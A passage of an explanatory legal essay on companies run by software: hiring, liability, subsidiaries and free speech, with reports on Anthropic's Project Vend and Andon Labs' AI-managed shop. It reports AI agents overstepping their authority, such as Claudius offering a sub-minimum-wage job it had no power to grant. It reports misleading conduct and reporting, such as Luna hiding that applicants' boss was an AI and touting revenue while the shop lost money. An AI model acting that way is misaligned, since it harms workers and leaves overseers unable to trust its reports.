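| Certify a yearly summary of injuries (many employers with more than ten staff) | Yes, a company executive |
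| Set shifts, supervise and discipline | Generally no |

Getting a tax number is the most awkward step. Since May 2019, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has required the responsible party named on the application to be an individual, unless the applicant is a government body. This person must control or direct the company and how its money is used. The IRS does not accept a nominee with only limited authority.

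A founder qualifies as the company's responsible party at the start. After the founder leaves, the company has 60 days to report a new one to the IRS, and it may have nobody who qualifies. Its employer identification number does not lapse, so it could keep paying wages while the IRS's records were wrong. It could instead give an employee real control over its money, but then software would no longer be fully in charge.

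The work-authorisation check is easier to arrange. The company must complete Form I-9 within three business days of the technician's start. A person must examine documents such as a passport and declare, under penalty of perjury, that they appear genuine and belong to the technician. The company can appoint almost anyone to do this, including a notary, but remains liable for that person's mistakes. If the company has joined E-Verify, the government's online checking system, its representative can examine copies and then meet the technician over live video. The company's software could also compare the documents, but a person must still sign the declaration.

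A company does not need a Form I-9 for an independent contractor. But it cannot turn an employee into a contractor just by calling them one, because courts look largely at how much control the company has over the work. A company whose algorithm sets workers' hours and monitors them through security cameras all day has a good deal of control.

### Human intermediaries

People restock the machines in Bayern's vending-machine business, and a company can also hire people to perform legal acts. The storage company could pay someone to sign a deed before a notary, swear to its answers in a lawsuit or speak for it in a small-claims court. It could also hire people with licences that software cannot get, such as an electrician to do its wiring. An LLC that wants its own contractor's licence in California needs a qualified individual for the application.

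To use most of its other powers, the company needs a person for some formality, and it finds that person by hiring. Like LoPucki's nominee directors, that person only has to follow orders and does not need to know that the orders come from software.

Hiring a person to meet a legal requirement works best when the law requires only a signature or a physical presence, and much less well when it requires someone with real control, as the IRS does. A hired person who claims to have control but doesn't is making a false statement, and one who has it is a check on the algorithm.

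Employees also make the company easier to sue, because their acts, and often their knowledge, count as the company's own. In the battery-fire case, the other business might struggle to prove knowledge from the software alone. But if a technician had noticed the batteries overheating and carried on, that business could rely on the technician's carelessness and knowledge. Staff can also refuse an order or report the company to a regulator.

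### Project Vend

In Project Vend, which began in early 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude could run a small shop in its San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. When it needed physical work done, it emailed Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, and the start-up's staff restocked the shop. Claudius started with $1,000 and had less than $800 after about a month, partly because it sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts.

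Even so, the researchers wrote that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon", as Perrigo reported for *TIME*. They reasoned that such a manager would only have to be competitive with a human at a lower cost, even if it was imperfect.

Anthropic's report on the second phase, in December 2025, describes newer models, better results and two offers that raised legal problems. In one, an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as chief executive, were keen until someone mentioned a 1958 statute against onion futures. (That ban covers trading on an exchange, so a private purchase might have been lawful, but neither agent had raised the question.)

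In the other, an employee reported thefts from the shop, and Claudius offered that employee a job as its security officer for $10 an hour. California's minimum wage was then $16.50, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

If Claudius had controlled a company and the employee had taken the job at the low wage, the company would still have owed the minimum wage. Workers cannot waive their right to it, so the employee could have worked the shifts and then claimed the difference.

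### Andon Market

Andon Labs went on from vending machines to shops and cafés. In San Francisco its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in an account and told an agent called Luna to make a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Andon Market opened in April 2026. (The Times gives the date as 10 April, Pirate Wires (2026) as 1 April.)

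Luna found painters, advertised for shop staff, interviewed candidates by phone or video and chose whom to hire. It could not handle some formalities, and Petersson said that people had helped with the lease and permits, SFist (2026) reports. Luna did not tell the first applicants at the outset that their boss would be an AI. One of them, Felix Johnson, asked during the interview whether he would ever speak to a human and was told no.

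Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs everyone at the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", in the words of its launch post. In the same post, which blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes, the company predicts that as such businesses spread, humans will not be able to stay in the loop and these guarantees will become unworkable.

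In April Luna was paying Johnson $24 an hour and two women $22, and explained that Johnson had more experience. The federal Equal Pay Act allows pay differences based on a real factor other than sex, which can include experience. If the explanation were wrong, the women's claim would be against Andon Labs, and they would not have to prove intent to discriminate.

Luna was not very good at routine management. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, though it found an employee at the last minute. Later in April, scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. By then the business had lost $13,000, while *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote for the shop's website, reported growing revenue.

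### An AI manager dismisses someone

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced what it believed was the first dismissal of a human employee by an AI boss, Luna. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and said that repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory and that Luna kept excusing the lateness.

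Luna had also struggled to enforce its other instructions. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then cancelled it, but the employee bought them anyway.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after a human told it about earlier warnings and prompted it again.

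Reports differ on who carried out the decision. Barmann writes that Luna went through the process and informed the employee. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, and Pirate Wires reports that Luna thought a human should have the conversation. Stan's account is more plausible because Andon Labs was the employer.

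On either account, it is an exaggeration to say that an AI fired someone. Humans raised the issue, supplied the missing facts and made the final decision, so legally this was closer to a manager acting on a consultant's advice. The experiment is better evidence of what an AI manager might decide if it had the authority. When Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models, the most advanced reached the same decision and weaker ones hesitated more.

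Petersson told a conference in June that the company's agents ran businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). That claim is overstated, at least for Andon Market. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that some staff found working for an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", while the employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called it the easiest job they had ever had.

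Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left by September and that humans still had to approve Luna's decisions. A clerk said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. Also in September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform for handing other businesses over to AI agents. Those businesses would not necessarily have a company like Andon Labs to support their staff.

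The shop was still running when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* covered it on 2 December. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the screen on the counter now shows Claude Fable 5.2. The staff have therefore had at least two models as their manager without changing employer.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, hires the baristas. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink within a few weeks of opening in mid-April, but had less than $5,000 left of its budget. Lichtenberg writes that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, but an inspector can check the working conditions without settling whether software may be the boss.

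### Who pays if the company doesn't?

If the storage company runs out of money while it owes its technician $6,000, the company is liable, and under the Fair Labor Standards Act a court can double the minimum wages and overtime it failed to pay. In an ordinary business the technician could often sue a human manager as well, because the Act's definition of an employer includes individuals who act for the company.

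Courts ask who really had control. In *Herman v. RSR Security Services* (1999), a federal appeals court in New York looked at who could hire and fire workers, who supervised and scheduled them, who set their pay, and who kept their employment records. In 2013, the same court held the supermarket owner John Catsimatidis personally liable because he controlled the company that employed the workers, even though he had not managed them day to day.

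At the storage company, the software meets all four parts of the *Herman* test, but the technician cannot sue software. A founder who left years ago meets none of them, but one who can still rewrite the program is more likely to be held liable, especially after using that power to change pay or staffing. The developer of a hosted model would probably not be liable, since it supplies the same service to thousands of businesses and does not choose the storage company's staff.

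Some states have extra rules for owners. In New York, the ten members with the largest stakes in an LLC are personally liable for its employees' unpaid wages. That rule does not help employees of a memberless LLC, and in Bayern's pair of LLCs it makes only the other company liable, which may be just as short of money.

A junior employee might be most at risk. When a company withholds tax from wages and does not pass it on, the IRS can collect the full amount from anyone who had the duty to pay it and wilfully failed to. A bookkeeper with power over the bank account who followed the software's instruction to pay the electricity bill first could owe the tax. Obeying orders is a poor defence. In *Howard v. United States* (1983), a federal appeals court held an executive liable even though his superior had told him not to pay.

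If no human is liable, the technician can collect unpaid wages only from what the company still owns. In bankruptcy, recent wages up to $17,150 per employee are paid before most unsecured debts, but after debts secured on the servers. A founder could protect the staff by putting a few months' wages in a separate account, or by having the company pay in advance.

### Laws that require a human decision

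Lawmakers have mostly worried about ordinary employers that let software manage people. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, describes an Amazon Flex delivery driver whom an automated system dismissed in 2021 after years of good performance, and who got automated replies when he or she complained. A federal bill, the No Robot Bosses Act of 2024, would have stopped employers from relying on software alone for such decisions, but Congress did not pass it.

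California state senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses" bill would have required human oversight when employers promoted, demoted, disciplined or dismissed workers, as Fortune (2025) reported. The legislature passed a narrower version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, partly because its notice requirements would have covered even harmless software.

California's privacy regulator has since made more limited rules. From 1 January 2027, businesses with more than about $26 million in yearly revenue, and some that trade in personal data, must tell workers when software replaces human judgement in important decisions about them. For a dismissal, the business must also let the worker opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human with the power to overturn it. An algorithm-controlled company of that size would have to give some person authority over its software, if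 only for appeals. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to tell workers about their use of AI and bans discriminatory uses, but it does not require a human reviewer.

The European Union is stricter about platforms that organise work through an app, such as delivery services. Under a 2024 directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must make any decision to suspend or end a worker's contract or account. An algorithm could still run most of the platform and recommend dismissals, but an operating agreement that made its output the company's final decision would not satisfy the directive.

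## Can it own, run and create other companies?

An algorithm-controlled company can own other companies, manage them and form new ones. The statutes generally give these powers to any "person", and a company is a person whether people or software make its decisions. It can use any one of these powers without having the others. A shareholder may have no say in daily business, a manager may own no part of the company, and whoever forms a company may have no connection with it soon afterwards.

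### Owning another company

The storage company could buy shares in its drive supplier or become the only member of a new LLC. Delaware's LLC statute counts corporations and other LLCs as persons, so they can be members. Bayern's pair of LLCs depends on this rule. Ownership is restricted in some industries (most states let only lawyers own a law firm), and the 2026 Delaware draft bill would bar one AIC from owning another.

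A majority shareholder can usually choose a corporation's board, but the law limits this power when two corporations own each other. In Delaware, a subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its own parent, because the parent's directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. LoPucki points out that a foreign parent can avoid this rule. In 1987 the Delaware Supreme Court let a Delaware subsidiary vote its shares in a Panamanian parent, because Panama's law allowed it. LLC statutes typically have no such restriction. Bayern adds that his two LLCs don't need to vote, because their operating agreements already leave the decisions to the software.

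### Managing another company: BA 230 Corporation

Companies have managed other companies for decades, and an LLC can name another company as its manager. Corporations are harder to manage this way, because a Delaware corporation's directors must be natural persons. Bayern concluded that this requirement made an autonomous corporation impossible.

LoPucki disagreed, because section 141(a) of the Delaware corporation statute puts a board in charge "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's certificate. To test whether a certificate could replace the board, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation in 2016. Its certificate says that it has no board and that BA 230 LLC manages it instead, and Delaware granted the charter.

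The state's acceptance of the certificate is fairly weak evidence that its management clause is valid. Under section 103 of the Delaware Code, the Secretary of State marks a certificate "Filed" on receiving the signed document and the fees. The office can refuse a certificate with an error or omission, but it does not rule on whether every clause is lawful and is not liable for accepting a defective one. A certified copy is prima facie evidence that the founders followed the required steps, so a court accepts that they did until someone proves otherwise. The filing therefore shows that BA 230 Corporation exists, but its management clause is valid only if it is "not contrary to the laws of this State". In *Rohe v. Reliance Training Network* (2000), a Delaware court struck down a clause in a filed certificate that would have kept certain directors in office without annual elections.

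The statute supports LoPucki better than the filing does. Section 102 lets a certificate limit directors' liability, and it extends this protection to any "other person or persons" who exercise the board's powers under section 141(a). The legislature evidently expected some corporations to give those powers to somebody other than the board. But a program is not a person, so a certificate could not safely name one as the manager, and BA 230's certificate does not try to. Software would be in charge only if the operating agreement of BA 230 LLC adopted the software's decisions.

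LoPucki also designed a pair of corporations that manage each other. The parent owns all the subsidiary's shares and issues none of its own, so it has no human shareholders. However, a few courts have treated a corporation's founders as its owners when it never issued shares, so a founder, or the founder's creditors, might later claim the parent. LoPucki's solution is to have another company found the parent, give up any claim to it, and then dissolve.

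Many other states follow the Model Business Corporation Act, which lets shareholders agree to abolish the board. A sole shareholder can do this, and that shareholder can be a company. Whoever takes over the board's powers also takes on a director's liability for using them. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, although a nominee who follows the software's instructions might formally satisfy the rule.

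A court may not consider any of these structures until long after the company has started trading. In one of Bayern's examples, an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and the house is worth $390,000 by the time the neighbours find out. If a court then dissolved the company, it would have to decide who gets the house and the profit. It is also unclear what claim the neighbours could bring. A creditor would have a better claim, but would usually rather be paid than see its debtor dissolved.

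### Forming a new company

Section 101 of the Delaware Code lets "any person, partnership, association or corporation" form a corporation, wherever the founder is based. LLCs are not on the list, but Delaware's general definition of "person" covers companies.

The state accepts electronic signatures on the certificate, but whoever signs it affirms under penalty of perjury that the facts in it are true, and a program cannot commit perjury. The storage company can avoid this problem by paying a formation service, whose employee signs as the founder. The statute provides for this, with rules for founders who act as someone else's employee or agent. The employee's role can end as soon as the new company has its own management.

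### Ten subsidiaries in a day

Suppose the storage company wants to divide its business among ten new Delaware LLCs. One will own the building, another the backup batteries, another the customer contracts, and so on. The storage company will be the only member of each, and each operating agreement will adopt the decisions of its own copy of the same software.

The filing fee for a Delaware LLC was still $110 in September 2026, according to ZenBusiness' *Delaware LLC Cost* (2026), so filing for ten cost $1,100. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2024) lists same-day service at an extra $100 per new LLC, which brings the total to $2,100, and one-hour service at an extra $1,000 per document, which brings it to $11,100. The state may since have raised the one-hour price, because a law signed in May 2026 increased the maximum it can charge for fast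 service.

Keeping the companies costs more than forming them. Delaware charged each LLC $300 a year before the same law raised the tax, and Capitol Services' *Delaware Fee and Annual Tax Changes* says owners will first pay the higher amount in 2027. Ten LLCs will therefore owe more than $3,000 a year, plus registered agents' fees.

The companies would exist by the evening, but they could not all do business yet. Banks usually want a tax number for each one, and the IRS issues only one a day to the same responsible party. If one person is the responsible party for all ten, getting the numbers takes at least ten days. A human also has to sign the deed to transfer the building, and transferring customers' contracts may require their consent.

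A cheaper method is to form one LLC and divide it into series, compartments that can each have their own property, debts and managers. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) suggests that a series LLC may essentially be a way to create many entities without dealing with the government each time. In Delaware, the operating agreement can create some kinds of series with no further filing. But many states have no series statute, and it is uncertain whether their courts would protect one series' property from another's debts.

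### What the law keeps separate

Each subsidiary owes only its own debts. If the batteries cause a fire and a neighbouring business wins $2 million from the battery company, the neighbour can take that company's assets, which might be worth $50,000, but not the building, which belongs to a different LLC. The storage company could lose its investment in the battery company, but as a member it does not owe the rest of the $2 million.

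Each subsidiary's contracts are also its own. A wholesaler that sells drives to one subsidiary cannot bill another for them, and only the subsidiary that made the contract can normally sue if the drives fail to arrive. A careful wholesaler would ask the parent to guarantee payment, as banks often do with small subsidiaries, but the victim of a fire has no chance to ask for a guarantee beforehand.

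Separate companies do not give the group a better route into federal court, because the subsidiaries of a stateless parent are stateless too.

The group also cannot use the transfers to escape existing debts, because creditors can reverse a transfer that a company made to avoid paying them. They can often reverse one without proving intent, if the company was insolvent and did not get reasonable value in return. This second rule is useful against an algorithm-controlled company because creditors don't have to show that software had an intent.

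### When courts ignore the separation

A court can sometimes make one company, or its owner, pay another company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The tests vary by state, but judges commonly ask whether the companies mixed their money, kept proper records and had enough assets for the business they ran. They usually also look for some fraud or injustice beyond the unpaid debt.

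*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) is close to the storage company's plan. A taxi that hit a pedestrian in New York belonged to one of ten corporations, each with two taxis and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. The pedestrian sued their owner, among others, arguing that the corporations were really one business. New York's highest court held that splitting up the business did not by itself make the owner personally liable, but that a larger group of companies might have to pay if it was actually running the business.

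On that reasoning, the fire victim would do better to pursue the other subsidiaries and the parent than to look for a human owner, because a memberless parent has none. Having no owner does not protect the parent itself, since courts have also pierced the veil of nonprofit corporations, which have no shareholders. A founder who has formally left but still controls the program could also be liable. In *Freeman v. Complex Computing* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a man who was neither a shareholder nor a director could count as a company's "equitable owner" because he dominated it.

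The victim may be able to sue the parent without piercing the veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent is liable for what it does itself in running a subsidiary's plant, but not merely because it controls the subsidiary. If the storage company's own copy of the software ordered the batteries past their limit, the victim could sue that company, as the parent, for its own negligence. The companies should therefore record which of them made each decision, because a judge may otherwise have to guess.

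### Does the same software mean the same controller?

LoPucki argues that a court has a basis for disregarding the separation between companies if one person controls them all, whereas a founder can give each company its own copy of an algorithm. This contrast seems overstated, because common control is normal in corporate groups and courts do not disregard the companies' separation for that reason alone. In the example, all ten subsidiaries also have the same owner, so they would be under common control even if each ran on different software.

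Identical code by itself is weak evidence of anything. Thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same AI model, and nobody would make one of them pay another's debts for that reason. In 2008 the Texas Supreme Court refused to hold companies liable for each other's debts merely because they shared things such as offices, employees and accounting, and sharing software seems similar.

The way the copies operate matters more. If each copy keeps its own records, sees only its own company's accounts and turns down deals that are bad for that company, the subsidiaries resemble ten shops whose managers took the same training course. If a single running system decides for all ten, they in effect have one manager, which is still lawful but makes abuse easier to prove. LoPucki notes that copies could also cooperate without any agreement, because each can predict what the others will do. A creditor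 might then find no instructions between the companies even though they behaved as one.

The most likely problem is that the software will mix the companies' money. If its goal is to maximise the group's profit, it might pay the battery company's bill from the building company's account because that account had the cash. In *Sea-Land Services v. Pepper Source* (1991), a federal appeals court relied on this kind of borrowing to find that the companies were not really separate, although it wanted further proof of injustice before making the other companies pay the debt. But software could also keep better records of loans between companies than most human managers do. The founder should give each copy of the software access to only one company's accounts and require a written contract for every transfer.

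Shared software matters more in employment law. A corporate group might try to stay below Title VII's 15-employee threshold by hiring two people in each of ten subsidiaries. Many courts add the employees together if the companies have connected operations and share management, ownership and control of staff. Using one algorithm to hire and schedule all 20 people would be strong evidence of these links.

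### How far personhood spreads

LoPucki quotes Bayern's remark that legal personhood is "like fire: it can be granted by anyone who already has it". In practical terms this is largely true. A human forms the storage company, which forms ten subsidiaries, and each of those could form ten more with other algorithms in charge. No human has to make the later decisions, although somebody may have to sign the forms. (Whether such copying is dangerous is a separate question.)

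But when the storage company forms a corporation or an LLC, it only files a document, and state law makes the new company a legal person. The Secretary of State has little discretion to refuse a proper filing, so Bayern could reply that the state's part is almost automatic. The legislature can still change the rules, and the state can dissolve a company. The new company also gets only the powers that the law gives to companies, as it would if a human had founded it.

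The comparison with fire works best for a general partnership, which needs no filing. Under the uniform partnership act that most states have adopted, two persons who run a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they do not intend to, and the partnership is a legal person separate from them. If two of the subsidiaries began renting out storage together and sharing the profits, their software could create a new legal person by accident. The two companies would then each be liable for all the partnership's debts, which could undo much of the protection the storage company had paid for.

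## Could it claim a right to free speech?

An algorithm-controlled company has a strong claim to free speech when a human owner has approved its message, but a much less certain one when no human was involved. The First Amendment stops governments from restricting speech, and the Supreme Court has long applied it to companies. The Court has given two reasons for this, and only one clearly extends to a company without people.

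Suppose a county asks its voters to approve a new tax on the electricity that data centres use. The tax would cost the storage company $60,000 a year, and its algorithm decides to spend $20,000 on advertisements opposing the tax. A newspaper could refuse to print them, because the First Amendment binds only governments. Could the county or the state forbid the advertisements?

### What companies have won

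In 1976 two banks and three other companies, including Gillette, wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax in Massachusetts. State law made it a crime for a company to spend money on a referendum that did not materially affect its business, and specified that a vote on taxing individuals never did. A company risked a fine of up to $50,000, and its officers up to a year in prison. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four.

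Justice Lewis Powell asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment protects, and wrote that the state court had been wrong to ask how far companies have First Amendment rights. He found that debate about taxes was clearly protected, and that its value to voters did not depend on who was speaking. The storage company's case looks even stronger than the banks', because the county tax would directly affect its business.

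*Bellotti* left open whether companies could also spend money to help or harm candidates. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, made a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, and wanted to offer it through video on demand. Federal law barred corporations from paying for such material shortly before an election. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held by a majority of five that the government may not limit independent political spending, meaning spending not coordinated with a candidate, merely because the speaker is a company.

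SCOTUSblog's *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* notes that a corporation still may not give money directly to a federal candidate's campaign. The Court treats contributions differently because a donor might give in exchange for political favours. The majority also upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves, and it did not decide whether the government may restrict spending by foreign companies.

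### People or listeners?

One reason to protect a company's speech is that the company consists of people. The majority in *Citizens United* described corporations as "associations of citizens", who do not lose their right to speak by acting together. A single owner seems to be enough, since the majority criticised the federal ban for covering even companies with only one shareholder.

The other justification is that the public benefits from hearing the speech, whoever produces it. Powell relied mainly on this idea in *Bellotti*, and the *Citizens United* majority added that the public should decide for itself which speakers deserve attention.

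On the second view, the speaker may not need any rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read the propaganda. In 2020 it confirmed that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own.

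Justice Byron White, dissenting in *Bellotti*, thought that neither justification strongly supported protecting an ordinary business's speech. Shareholders invest to make money and do not share political opinions, so the company's campaigns express nobody's beliefs. The public also loses little if the company stays silent, because its owners, staff and customers can make the same arguments. White concluded that ideas which no individual has chosen deserve less protection. The majority replied that this reasoning would also weaken the protection of newspaper editorials.

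That reply helps an algorithm-controlled company, though perhaps not much. Editorials often express a collective view, but people still write and approve them.

Justice William Rehnquist argued in a separate dissent that a company has only the rights it needs for the purposes for which the state created it, and that a business does not need to campaign on matters unrelated to its property. His view would leave the storage company worse off under any management, but the Court has now rejected that view twice.

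### Three versions of the storage company

In the simplest version, a human owner reads the advertisement against the electricity tax and approves it. Both justifications apply. Software wrote the text, but that matters no more than if the owner had hired an advertising agency to write it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects AI-generated text as an amplified form of human speech, but not necessarily as the speech of a separate legal entity. Protection for the owner's advertisement depends only on the first claim.

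In the second version, the owner has told the software to keep costs down and never sees the advertisement. The software chooses to oppose the tax, writes the arguments and buys the space. The owner set the goal but took no position on the tax, and might even vote for it.

Shareholders of large companies rarely see the advertisements either. The majority in *Bellotti* thought it was enough that shareholders could elect different directors, change the company's charter or sell their shares. The storage company's owner has more control, because the owner can tell the software to stop. But in a large company, a human manager has chosen the message. A court would probably still protect the storage company's advertisement, since opposing a tax follows fairly directly from an instruction to cut costs. Protection might be less certain if the software decided that the best way to cut costs was to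 campaign about immigration.

In the third version, the founder has left, the company has no members, and the software makes every decision, so the company is not an association of citizens. Bayern's pair of LLCs would not be one either, because no human being appears anywhere in the chain of ownership. The company could point to its employees, but maintaining its servers does not make a technician part of a political campaign.

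The founder's instructions might link the advertisement to a human speaker. If they included "oppose every tax on data storage", the advertisement would express a human's opinion, much as a charity may go on arguing for its founder's cause. An instruction to stay in business would be a weaker link, particularly if the founder wrote it years before anyone proposed the tax.

The listener justification still applies when the company has no humans left in it, because voters get the same information as in the first version, and some of it may be hard to find elsewhere. White's point that other people could make the same arguments is fair for the general case against the tax, but less convincing for facts from the company's own accounts about how the tax would affect storage prices.

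But the judges who developed this reasoning were thinking of organisations run by people. Powell listed the possible sources of speech as a "corporation, association, union, or individual". The reasoning is also very broad, because it would protect useful statements by a program that had no company. On this view, the company mainly gives the program's listeners somebody who can go to court, since software cannot sue.

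### What the justices said about AI in Moody

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or rank users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, but indicated that a platform's choices about its main feed can be protected expression.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about how platforms make those choices. In her view, if people decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their choice, even if nobody checks each deletion. She was less sure about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove "hateful" content, and she left that question unanswered. The AI then decides what is hateful, so perhaps no human has made an expressive choice. That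 is close to the second version of the storage company, in which the owner sets a goal and the software works out what to say.

Three other justices raised a similar doubt. In a passage that Civitas Institute quotes, they observed that researchers often cannot explain why an AI system made a particular decision, and asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* therefore counted four justices who had raised questions about AI. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, an analysis by the privacy group EPIC, infers that the protection of a machine's decision may depend on how closely the decision reflects human choices.

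None of these remarks is binding, and they concern software that sorts other people's posts. A feed might only reflect what each user likes to watch, but an advertisement that says "Vote no" expresses an opinion. The storage company would have trouble showing whose opinion it is.

Barrett also explained that companies have First Amendment rights because they are "composed of human beings" who have them. If a majority of the Court made that a requirement, the memberless company would probably lose.

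### Garcia and later cases

The leading decision on whether a chatbot's words are speech came in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando was "not prepared" to hold that the output of the company's large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces text, was speech "at this stage", but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it, according to MTSU, a university that runs a First Amendment website. Courthouse News reports that she wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

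The two parts of the ruling are hard to reconcile, because users can have a right to receive speech only if the output is speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, also finds it odd that the company could invoke its users' rights when its own role in the speech was so unclear.

The storage company would have a clearer claim that the advertisement was its own statement, because its operating agreement makes the software's output the company's act. But a private agreement cannot create a constitutional right. A judge could accept that the company made the statement and still ask whether the First Amendment protects this kind of speaker.

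FIRE, a free-speech campaign group, argued in a brief that Conway's decision broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, also argued that she was wrong. The parties later settled, so the case produced no final ruling. Another trial judge could follow Conway's reasoning or ignore it.

In July 2026 Google failed to win dismissal of a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI produced, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A company can be liable for its software's output even if that output counts as speech, because the First Amendment only partly protects false statements about people.

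In August a federal court in San Jose refused requests by several large technology companies in a dispute about how platforms treat content. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) says the court protected a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it, and strongly disagrees with the court. State trial courts have also let most of the states that sued TikTok in October 2024 proceed. One explanation is that a feed designed only to predict what users will watch does not express TikTok's own views.

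Calvert (2026) suggests in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that these questions may be on their way to the Supreme Court. A widow who says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband is suing OpenAI and disputes its free-speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### The scholars' disagreement

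*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the First Amendment covers AI-generated content, partly because the Court has long protected corporate speech. Barthold adds the practical argument in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) that if AI output is not speech, the government can decide what AI may say. Barthold has recorded a podcast episode that calls Barrett's concurrence "Wholly Wrong".

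That practical argument is good, and it applies to the memberless company. If the company had no First Amendment protection, a state could let it praise the electricity tax but punish it for criticising the tax.

Others look for a human behind the output. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson wrote in 2023 that AI companies train their models to produce some kinds of content and avoid others, and so use them to create speech that fits the companies' preferences. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents this argument but notes that one can reasonably deny that setting such guidelines is expression. Even if the argument succeeds, it gives a right to the developer of the storage company's model, and the developer may have no opinion about the county's tax.

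Amanda Peters, one of the sceptics, argues that an AI editor does not serve the values behind the First Amendment, even if it resembles a human editor. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) contrasts treating AI as a speaker with an approach from consumer protection law, which treats it as a product that may mislead or manipulate people. The two approaches are partly compatible, since a court could protect the storage company's opinions about tax and still hold it liable for a sales chatbot that deceived customers.

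Megan Iorio, a lawyer at EPIC, said at a September event held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that not everything an AI system produces is speech, but that officials may well try to control which opinions people hear from it. Judging each restriction by what it targets seems more workable than deciding once and for all whether AI can speak. It is also closer to the question Powell asked in *Bellotti*.

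### Advertising and lobbying

Ordinary advertising has the most secure protection of all the storage company's speech. The Supreme Court protects it mainly because customers benefit from the information, and that reason applies even if no human wrote the advertisement. But a government can ban misleading advertisements, so the company could not use free speech to defend a false claim that it keeps three copies of every file.

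Companies may also lobby. The First Amendment protects "the right of the people" to petition the government, and the Court has applied this right to corporations. The phrase "the people" gives an opponent of the memberless company a slightly better argument than the free speech clause does, which does not say whose speech it protects.

Congress can make lobbyists disclose their work, as the Court held in 1954, but the current federal statute was not written with software in mind. It defines a lobbyist as an "individual" whom a client employs or pays, and it requires a company with lobbyists on staff to register. If the storage company's software wrote to members of Congress, the company might have no lobbyist to register. If it hired a human lobbyist, that person might have to register and name the company as the client, but the form has no question about whether software gives the instructions.

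### Spending on elections

*Bellotti* applies fairly directly to the campaign against the electricity tax, at least if the company has a human owner. Under *Citizens United*, such a company could also pay for advertisements against a member of Congress who supported a similar tax, as long as it did not coordinate with the opposing candidate. A person would have to certify to the Federal Election Commission, under penalty of perjury, that the spending was independent.

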